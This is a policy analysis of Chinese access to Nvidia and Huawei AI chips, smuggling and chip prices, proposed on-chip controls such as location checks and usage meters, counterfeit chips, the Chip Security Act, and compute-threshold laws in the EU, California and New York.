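The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. According to ServerNews, the H200 brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Since the company expected total revenue of about $91 billion, that was at most about $0.9 billion. With the $2.4 billion from the following quarter, Nvidia's reported Chinese sales of these chips in 2026 come to no more than about $3.3 billion. That is at most about $5,500 per chip, far below any quoted price for an H200. Perhaps Nvidia hadn't yet booked the revenue for many of the chips, or had counted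 it under another country. The Hong Kong figure may also be too high.

Nvidia disclosed in November that it had stopped the licensed shipments, but the halt may not last. Three days after the disclosure, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy of allowing H200 sales, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Huang, who had lobbied for those sales and resigned earlier in the month, returned as Nvidia's CEO and chairman on 23 November (Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026)).

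Low H200 sales in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies had come to prefer Huawei. Their other orders suggest they still preferred Nvidia. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing could block them too, but the companies would have had little reason to order them if they were content with domestic chips.

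Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas data centres by the end of 2027 (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). When the United States moved to restrict such rentals in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). His remark suggests that Tencent could not simply have bought Ascend chips instead, though he had a reason to exaggerate the harm.

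### Training on Nvidia, running on Huawei

Chinese buyers have gone much further in replacing Nvidia chips for running finished models (inference) than for training new ones. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy some Nvidia H200s for training, but should give Chinese chips priority for inference. The government wants domestic chips to do both jobs, so this exception is fairly strong evidence that they can't yet, at least in the quantities companies need.

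DeepSeek, the best-documented case, disclosed that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and the United States banned its sale there in October 2023. DeepSeek may have owned many more chips than it used for that run. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* noted in early 2025 that outside estimates of DeepSeek's stock of H100s and H800s varied widely.

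DeepSeek said it had adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's Ascend chips. A developer can train a model on one chip and then adapt it to run on another, so the statement doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, offers technical evidence on that point. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers generated by a formula from a chosen starting value, or seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. The chip divides this work among its cores, and the number of cores affects where each random number ends up in the model. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 cores and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original ones. The researchers searched about 6 trillion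 combinations of seed and layout for initial numbers that matched the published models.

V3 matched Hopper. The smaller version of V4 matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and the larger matched one with 152. The weakest individual test the researchers reported reached 20 sigma, a measure of how far a result exceeds chance. They expected the best accidental match in their search to reach about 8 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for each of 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

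The match identifies the chips on which DeepSeek created V4's starting values. The method can't rule out that DeepSeek then trained the model on something other than Blackwells, though that would be odd. It also doesn't show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that renting Blackwells abroad did not seem to be illegal for a Chinese company. Unemployment Labs, a small independent group, published the work on its own website, so confirmation by others would help, and is possible because the model weights are public.

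The researchers also estimated that training the larger version of V4 took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, though anything from 750 to 6,000 is possible. A few thousand chips would hardly change Bernstein's market shares, but were apparently enough to train one of China's leading models.

Recent models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group also matched Blackwell, while the newest readable ones from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper. One exception is Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods" (large clusters of chips specialised for AI), and the researchers found no Nvidia trace in the weights. Meituan may have trained the model on a substitute for Nvidia's chips, but its description doesn't identify the chipmaker, and the lack of a trace is consistent with its account but doesn't prove it.

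DeepSeek's plans for inference rely much more on domestic hardware. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. That is half the 320,000 Epoch AI thought Huawei could make in 2026, and they would cost about $6 billion at Huawei's September price. DeepSeek will probably receive them over a longer period, if it gets them all.

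Training may also move to domestic chips later. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks DeepSeek and Huawei are probably working hard on training future models with them, while Phelix Lee of Morningstar expects no abrupt switch. Huawei's chip subsidiary says that software, once the main obstacle, has become a much smaller one over the past 18 months. The subsidiary has a commercial interest in saying so, but DeepSeek has published tools that make Huawei's Ascend chips easier to program, which should make switching easier for other developers too.

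### What buyers pay for forbidden chips

A smuggled chip comes with legal risk and no warranty. If people pay extra for one when they could buy a domestic chip legally, they value the smuggled chip more.

One person told Reuters that by the end of October 2026 a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a much lower price of 437,350 yuan each for two H200 cards, from a university's procurement record of the same month. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT in September.

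| Chip and source of price | Yuan per chip | Yuan per PFLOPS at 8 bits | Yuan per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, server quote | 750,000 | 375,000 | 156,000 |
| H200, university purchase | 437,350 | 219,000 | 91,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, Huawei's quote | 250,000 | 250,000 | 63,000 |

At the server quote, the H200 costs one and a half times as much as the Ascend per unit of processing speed and about two and a half times as much per unit of bandwidth. At the university's price, it is slightly cheaper per unit of processing speed and about 46 per cent more expensive per unit of bandwidth. The size of the premium therefore depends heavily on which price is typical, and the server quote, the higher of the two, is only an asking price.

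Sellers offered Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan. If such a server holds eight B300s, each chip costs about $375,000, around nine times the $40,000 price used earlier. Even at that price, the buyer pays only about 50% more per unit of 4-bit speed than for a 950DT.

Some of the premium must come from scarcity, because the H200's price tripled in the year to October 2026 while the chip itself stayed the same. Huawei had sold out of 910Cs and was short of newer models, so a buyer who turned down a smuggled Nvidia chip might have faced a long wait. Buyers may also have years of software written for Nvidia chips. The prices are therefore good evidence that some buyers can't easily make do with domestic chips, but weaker evidence of how much worse those chips are. They also reflect only the buyers still looking for Nvidia chips, who are the ones that want them most.

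Estimates of how many chips smugglers deliver vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Straits Times describes the smuggling of Nvidia's best chips as modest. The Institute for Progress expected smuggling to supply 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power at the end of 2027, less than a quarter of what it expected from overseas rental.

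Documented cases add up to much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, which seems right because it could count only chips named in documents.

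The criminal cases involve far larger sums:

- Singapore charged three men with deceiving Dell and Supermicro to obtain $390 million of servers containing Nvidia chips, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.
- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a case over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. President Trump said on the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.
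- The American case of March 2026, mentioned earlier, alleges a conspiracy worth billions of dollars.

C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of diverting chips, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Nobody has shown publicly how much of it went to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the firm in June 2025, and the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

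A Washington Post investigation found that banned chips, including the B300, were still openly sold in Shenzhen's electronics market that month despite enforcement, according to the Hindi-language news site Jagran (2026).

### Why few Ascends go abroad

Huawei wants foreign customers, and Beijing supports a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. But Xu says the company supplies only a limited number of customers elsewhere because demand in China is still unmet, and he doesn't expect Huawei to threaten Nvidia outside China for some time. An executive is unlikely to invent such a weakness, and his statement fits the production estimates.

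So a data-centre company in Malaysia that can't get an American licence may be unable to get many Huawei chips either. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thinks China could gain market share in Southeast Asia once it makes more advanced chips and prices them more competitively.

### Whether the controls speeded up the switch

Huang argued to Trump that selling chips to China would keep the country dependent on American technology and slow its own chipmaking. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, told Myre that China's military and intelligence services would use the chips against American interests. Both could be right. Alperovitch's objection is a reason for the United States not to sell the chips, but it doesn't show whether refusing to sell them helped Huawei.

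There is a good case that the controls helped China develop its own chips. Before 2022 a Chinese company had little reason to rewrite its software for a weaker chip. The controls cut off the better chips, so Huawei gained customers without having to match their quality, and those orders brought it money and practice. Xu's pitch about reliable supply works only because American supply is unreliable. CSIS argues that the restrictions also changed government policy, because Beijing had assumed that Western technology would remain available and put too little into chip research until the United States cut it off.

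Yet China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that the government is putting well over $150 billion into chipmaking from 2014 to 2030, an effort that began five years before Washington restricted Huawei and eight years before it restricted AI chips. Wang doubts that Nvidia's access to the Chinese market would affect China's pursuit of self-sufficiency. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, who favours strict controls, says that keeping China dependent indefinitely was never realistic.

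Shortages also weaken the case. Huawei already sells nearly every AI chip it can make, so extra demand from buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips cannot increase its output this year. For the same reason, a shipment of H200s would mostly add to China's computing power instead of taking sales from Huawei. The extra demand can still raise Huawei's prices and profits, as the theory of scarce substitutes predicts. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT sharply in 2026, although it told customers that components were in short supply.

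Huawei's market share also overstates China's ability to make its own chips. According to CSIS, the company deceived TSMC into manufacturing about 2 million processor dies for its Ascend 910 series. Each 910C uses two dies, so these could supply up to a million chips. Many of the "domestic" chips that replaced Nvidia's therefore contained processor dies made in Taiwan.

Neither account fully explains the timing of Nvidia's decline. Its share fell from 95 to 40 per cent, if Huang's figure is right, while the United States was tightening its rules. Bernstein forecast a further drop in 2026, after Washington had reopened the market, and Beijing's import limits are the obvious cause. But the H20 ban had helped persuade Beijing to impose those limits, so American policy may still be partly responsible.

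Some supporters of the controls accept that they speed up Chinese self-reliance but still think them worthwhile. According to Rhodium Group, American policymakers took this effect for granted by early 2025. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security expects China to build a domestic AI chip industry eventually, and he considers limits on chipmaking tools the most important way to hold it back. People who hold this view judge the controls by how many years they gain or lose.

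A fair test would compare AI chips with another type of chip that China also wanted to make itself but that American companies could still sell there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese makers' share of sales in China rose over four years from 5 to 60 per cent for AI chips and from 10 to 30 per cent for the unrestricted type. If state policy explains the 20-point rise in the unrestricted type, it might also explain 20 of the 55 points in AI chips, and the controls might explain the other 35.

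Ordinary computer memory is a possible comparison because foreign companies could still sell it in China. CXMT and its Chinese rivals nevertheless went from almost nothing to about 5 per cent of the world market in five years, which suggests that state policy can achieve a good deal without a ban on sales. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the United States restricted tools for making advanced memory. Chinese buyers may also have become wary of every American component after seeing what happened to Huawei, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of the controls.

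To judge what China can build, researchers would need to compare output and quality over time, not market share. A narrower test could use the three months when Nvidia couldn't sell the H20. If companies that depended on the H20 ordered many more of Huawei's Ascend chips than companies with large stocks or data centres abroad, the ban probably caused the difference. Huawei and the companies have those order records but haven't published them.

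## Controls built into chips, and the chips that lack them or fake them

Nobody knows how many of Nvidia's chips smugglers have taken into China, partly because a seller usually can't track a chip once the customer has it. A control built into the chip keeps working after the sale. Depending on the design, it can report the chip's location, measure how much computation the chip does, prove which software it runs, or shut the chip down.

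### How the mechanisms work

Location verification uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. In the method described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge over the internet. The chip signs its answer with a private key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. Several servers in different places do this to narrow down where the chip could be.

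Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Malaysia on a congested line. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the timing can't rule that out.

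The method can only place a chip within an area tens to hundreds of miles across, according to Burga in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. That is precise enough for Malaysia but perhaps not for northern Vietnam, which borders China. Burga argues that when a chip stops answering, officials at least know where to look. But many honest owners would also have silent chips, because some data centres stay off the internet for security and big cloud companies don't run all their chips at once.

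A usage meter keeps a running total of the operations a chip performs, which the chip's owner can't wind back. An inspector adds up the signed totals from all the chips in a training run. In the 10,000-chip run described earlier, each meter would show about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them a weak basis for a control because they weren't meant to stop an owner from faking the readings.

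Remote attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running. The maker puts a secret key into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it runs only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature. It then computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs it with the secret key and sends it to the inspector, who compares it with a list of approved versions. A meter needs something like this because its reading is only as reliable as the firmware that reports it.

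The H100 already supports attestation because cloud customers want to know that nobody has altered the machine they rent. A control built into the chip, however, may have to work against the chip's owner, who has physical access to it. Ansari adds that the H100's attestation covers work on a single chip, while a large training run uses thousands.

An expiring licence adds a way to stop the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as a signed file that names one chip and allows it a fixed amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator gets a new licence. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 29 days. If the regulator renewed licences only for chips that had passed a location check, a smuggled chip would be useless within about a month. Intel already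 sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features when the customer pays.

### Which of these exist

Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close each is to working. The list includes some things governments already do, such as inspecting sites and licensing exports. The table shows a selection.

| Mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection, rough power monitoring, export controls | Usable now |
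| Location checks by software, a register of chips | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Attestation that can withstand a hostile government | Needs research |
| Operation meters, off-switches | Needs research |
| Several governments jointly approving each training run | Speculative |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters and off-switches, are among the least mature. Ansari based these ratings on published work, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

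Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop an on-chip meter, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had one. If the firms started in January 2027, enough chips would have meters between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari worries that advanced chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies by then. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would be making the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year in 2030.

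Companies keep buying chips without these mechanisms, and Nvidia alone may make 5.9 million in 2026. O'Gara and colleagues therefore highly value anything that works on chips people already own, as location software does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports requiring such software, says that working prototypes already run on H100s. Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before Congress requires it. The fund replies that validating it at that scale requires deploying it first.

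Ansari thinks these chips don't have to be impossible to break into. A commercial firm will comply if cheating costs more than complying. A government could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so for thousands of chips would not be worth the expense, and inspectors might find traces of the tampering. Ansari compares this with nuclear inspections, which aim to detect interference rather than make it impossible.

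### What a built-in control costs

Location checks are cheap. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips a year, even the higher running cost is $12.50 per chip. Changing the chip itself is harder. CSIS says that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, and that major changes usually take two to three years from concept to validation.

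The loss of performance is harder to estimate. In one design that Ansari reviews, 10,000 small security circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, although Ansari suspects that protecting them properly would need more space. In another design, a separate processor would check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

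False alarms could be a bigger problem than lost speed. Some designs would shut a chip down if a sensor detected tampering. If each chip's sensor gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have almost three a day.

CSIS warns that attackers could exploit a chip's regular contact with an outside server for spying or sabotage. Customers with the most to protect often keep their systems off the internet, and a location check would require them to open a connection.

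Foreign buyers also worry that the US government might one day use the feature against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineering and servers cost $60 per chip and a 1 per cent loss of performance costs $300. If the buyer also sees a 5 per cent chance that Washington will disable a $30,000 chip, the expected loss is $1,500, about four times the other costs combined. The total of $1,860 is still below $2,000, the most the buyer would accept in the second row of the earlier table. If the buyer's estimate of the risk rises to 6 per cent, the total becomes $2,160 and the buyer would choose the foreign chip.

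A location check can't disable anything, but a buyer may not be able to confirm that the firmware does nothing else, or that a later update won't add an off-switch. One remedy would be to require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip. Ansari reports that people have proposed this only in outline.

China objected to Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, although no law required the chip to contain a tracker. This suggests that a tracking feature can cause distrust before it exists. CSIS notes that Chinese regulators also cited claims by American experts that such chips could be disabled remotely. But Beijing was already trying to steer companies towards domestic chips, and those companies kept ordering Nvidia's products. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a government can use suspicion than of how much suspicion bothers buyers.

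CSIS expects the suspicion to spread to friendlier countries. It warns that foreign suppliers could present themselves as "more neutral alternatives", and that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel might gain customers without having better products. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of US control through its software and partly because of rising costs.

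For AI chips, this looks like a risk for later years. No company in the four countries sells anything close to Nvidia's best chips in large numbers, and a newcomer would probably have its chips made at TSMC, so US rules could apply to it. Huawei is the more obvious rival, but for now it has few chips to spare for foreign customers.

### Chips the control doesn't reach

A built-in control works only on chips that contain it. Suppose that 7,500 of the chips in the 10,000-chip run came from a maker that doesn't fit meters. The meters on the other 2,500 would accurately record about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the run would appear to be below a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP when it had used more than three times that much. Mixing different makers' chips in one run is awkward, so a developer would more likely use only unmetered chips and report nothing.

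*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions push people towards unmonitored hardware and suppliers unless they have a monitored alternative. Its evidence includes smuggling cases and the spread of AI models that run on ordinary computers. This shows that people get round restrictions, but not how many would have kept using a monitored chip if one had been available.

Burga's proposal would give buyers a reason to stay with chips that have security features. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in a partly restricted country could have bought the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga would have cut this limit to 200 in countries where diversion was a concern, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. The rule is gone, so the numbers are obsolete, but the US government could offer the same bargain through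 the licences that data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere now need. A July 2025 draft text posted by the House Rules Committee also suggests that chip security could lead to larger and faster shipments.

Burga cites as a precedent a 2016 decision to exempt data from certain export rules if the owner encrypted it to a set standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer storage that meets the standard. But customers wanted encryption regardless of the exemption, and few would ask for a tracker.

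The bargain could well work in Malaysia or Brazil. Burga wouldn't offer it to China, because a determined government might defeat the mechanism, so the bargain gives Chinese buyers no reason to keep using compliant chips. Buyers also need to trust that they will get the reward, and one who watched the US government block the H20 and then allow it again three months later might not count on getting 1,700 chips next year.

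Another answer is to require the feature from every chipmaker in the allied countries, which would deal with the "neutral" rivals that CSIS has in mind. The number of factories is small enough to make this realistic. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, with TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominating the most advanced production. But the number of designers is growing. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started designing their own chips, so a mechanism would have to work on many different products. The rule would also not cover SMIC and Huawei, the suppliers that matter most for China.

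Buyers might still accept the control if compliant chips were good enough. In the worked example, a buyer would tolerate a control costing up to $2,000 if the foreign chip delivered half as much computation as the compliant one, and up to $50,000 if it delivered only a fifth as much. Forecasts that Nvidia's lead over Huawei will reach about 17 times in 2027 therefore look reassuring, at least where customers are allowed to buy Nvidia's best chips.

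Better performance may not persuade Chinese customers to accept chips with built-in controls. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that the United States lets them buy, and Nvidia has stopped shipping it under licence. Huawei's 960DT is due to match the H200's 8-bit speed in early 2027. To keep a large lead over Huawei in the Chinese market, the United States would have to allow sales of better chips, which its export controls are meant to prevent. And no lead is likely to persuade a developer who wants a chip that doesn't report a forbidden training run.

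### Counterfeits

A developer who prefers an uncontrolled chip may still have to show an inspector a controlled one, and a fake could serve that purpose. Engineers usually distinguish seven kinds of counterfeit electronics:

- Recycled: somebody removes a used part from old equipment and sells it as new.
- Remarked: the seller changes the label to claim a higher grade, a later date or a different maker.
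- Overproduced: a factory makes more than the designer ordered and sells the rest.
- Defective: a part that failed the factory's tests reaches the market anyway.
- Cloned: a manufacturer copies the design without permission.
- Tampered: somebody alters the part so that it behaves differently.
- Falsely documented: the papers misstate where the part came from or which tests it passed.

The best-known count of fake parts in military equipment comes from a 2012 report by the US Senate Armed Services Committee, which found about 1,800 suspected cases in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. The committee's staff traced about 100 cases through the supply chain, and more than 70 per cent led to China. In a related test, government auditors posed as a company and bought 16 military-grade parts online. None was genuine, and four had part numbers that the auditors had made up.

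An earlier Commerce Department survey found that reported counterfeit incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008. More recently, ERAI, a company that collects reports from the electronics trade, has logged roughly 500 to 1,000 suspect parts a year. These figures can't be combined into a trend because they cover different companies and count different things. They also leave out fakes that nobody noticed or reported.

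Many of the fakes the Senate found were old or cheap parts, often salvaged from scrap. A modern AI chip is much harder to clone, and anyone with a factory good enough to copy an H200 could profit from selling the chip openly. Passing off a weaker chip as an H200 is easier, but a customer who runs a speed test would soon find out.

In the ordinary counterfeit trade, the buyer is deceived and has good reason to complain. A developer who knowingly uses a fake chip to deceive an inspector has no reason to report it. Industry figures like these rely on complaints, so they would miss such fakes.

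Counterfeit AI chips remain mostly a projected risk, since nobody has publicly documented them at scale. The known smuggling cases involve genuine chips. Gomes notes that the smugglers in the $160 million case of December 2025 falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. The closest thing to counterfeiting is an allegation in the March 2026 case involving the server maker Super Micro. A headline in Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* refers to $2.5 billion of smuggled chips and "fake servers". If the fake servers stood in for machines that had already gone to China, they were meant to deceive anyone checking the inventory.

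To detect fakes, a compliance scheme needs each chip to have an identity that nobody can copy. A printed serial number isn't enough, because anyone can reprint it. Each chip needs a secret key that its owner can't read, and the maker has to enter the matching public key in a register before the chip leaves the factory. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a new random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature using the public key in the register.

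Replaying a recorded answer would fail, because the number is different each time. The register also helps expose other frauds. If a key isn't listed, the chip isn't what its owner claims. If chips in two places answer with the same key at once, at least one is a copy. And if the key belongs to a chip that its owner reported as scrapped, somebody has put the chip back into use. Ansari mentions that chips could also be identified by tiny physical differences between them, but says that this needs more research.

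Even a perfect register covers only the chips entered in it. An inspector's check wouldn't catch an unregistered Ascend chip, because its owner would never present it. A register also protects less when the chip maker cheats, because the maker decides which chips get a key. This would be a serious problem for any register that rival governments shared.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

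As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act gave the US government 180 days to impose location checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that American chips must not end up with the Chinese military.

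The revised bill and an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June both give the Commerce Department a year. The amendment calls for a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending under the bill at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, not including what chipmakers would spend.

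The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But on 30 November the company announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible.

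The Chip Security Act gained support in November after the scandal that led to Jensen Huang briefly losing his job. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say the scandal prompted members of both parties to push for stricter export controls in the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to include the act in that bill, Eastland reports. The act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

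The Commerce Department's choice between location tracking and periodic audits, which the committee's version allowed, matters a great deal. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for one. That is a real weakness if the allegation about fake servers is true.

The June amendment covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. As worded, it would not require a tracker on a chip already installed in a Malaysian data centre unless the owner re-exported or transferred it.

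## Limits on AI training in a country that can get or make its own chips

Suppose the United States banned companies from training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The limit could fail if a company in Texas secretly exceeded it using chips that officials didn't know about. It could also fail if every American company obeyed it but a company in Hangzhou used Huawei chips to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

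The Texas company is evading the limit, so the usual remedies for lawbreaking apply, such as audits, informants and heavy fines. The limit doesn't apply to the Hangzhou company, which is a competitor, so even perfect enforcement in Texas wouldn't slow it down. The United States would have to restrict that company's supply of chips, stay far enough ahead to tolerate the competition, or reach an agreement with China.

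People often confuse evasion of a limit with competition from countries outside it. The prospect that China will make its own chips is a serious objection to a limit meant to prevent dangerous models everywhere, but it has little bearing on whether American companies would obey an American limit. A register of every chip in the United States would make evasion harder but would not affect foreign competition.

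### What a rule attaches to

| The rule attaches to | Example | Does the chip's maker matter? | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip sale | US licences for Nvidia's H200 | Yes | Buy from a seller outside the rule |
| The chip | A usage meter or location check | Yes, unless every maker installs it | Use a chip without the feature |
| The data centre | Reports on computing capacity or power use | No | Hide the site, split it up or rent abroad |
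| The developer and training run | Training thresholds in the EU, California and New York | No | Conceal the run, or train and sell outside the territory |

Foreign and home-made chips weaken rules on sales and on the chips themselves the most. Besides meters and trackers, Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how fast chips can exchange data, so that owners can't join too many into one cluster. A chipmaker the rule doesn't cover could leave the limit out.

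A rule on data centres still covers a company that switches to Huawei chips, but the government may find it harder to catch that company breaking the rule because it can't check the company's reports against Nvidia's sales records. Malaysia's planned disclosure rule should help because it covers power use as well as chip imports. A data centre could leave smuggled chips out of its import figures, but they would still add to its power use.

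*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building up domestic rules in stages. Developers would first notify the government before a very large training run, and might later need its approval. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. They could also send a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip, because a chip busy with a secret training run would answer late. Only companies that accepted this oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for a very large run.

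President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, combined two of these approaches. Companies had to report any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with half that peak, running at 30 per cent of its own peak speed, would complete a 10^26 run in about 77 days. A rule on clusters alone would therefore have missed some of the runs the government wanted reported.

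### Thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The text (European Commission, *Article 51*) doesn't mention who made the chips. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the act use the earlier formula for a training run and apply it to "GPUs or other hardware units". A developer that mixes chips uses their average speed, weighted by the number of each.

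In the earlier example, where only a quarter of the run's chips had meters, the EU's rules would still require the developer to count all 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers can also estimate the total without counting chips. For many large language models it is roughly

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's internal numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 111 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out almost exactly at the EU threshold. This gives a regulator a useful cross-check. Anyone with a copy of the model can count its parameters, so a developer who hid half its chips would have to falsify its data records as well.

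The check is imprecise because the guidelines allow estimates to be off by 30 per cent. A developer who honestly reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10^25.

A developer that wants to stay below the compute threshold may also have easier options than buying foreign chips. For example, it can leave out of its training total the compute spent on failed experiments and on training a larger model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one. The Commission can partly address this by classifying a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of its training total.

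California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, sets the same threshold. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended act in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither threshold depends on where a chip came from.

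None of the three laws sets a maximum size for a training run. They mostly require developers to assess risks, publish information and report serious incidents. Both states place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York comes closest to a permit system, because these large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

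The penalties in New York are small compared with the cost of training. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a 10^26 run on the kind of chip described below would cost about $185 million, while the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Complying is also fairly cheap, so developers have little reason to look for unregistered chips. If they comply with these laws, that would therefore be weak evidence that they would obey a real cap, which could cost them a product worth billions.

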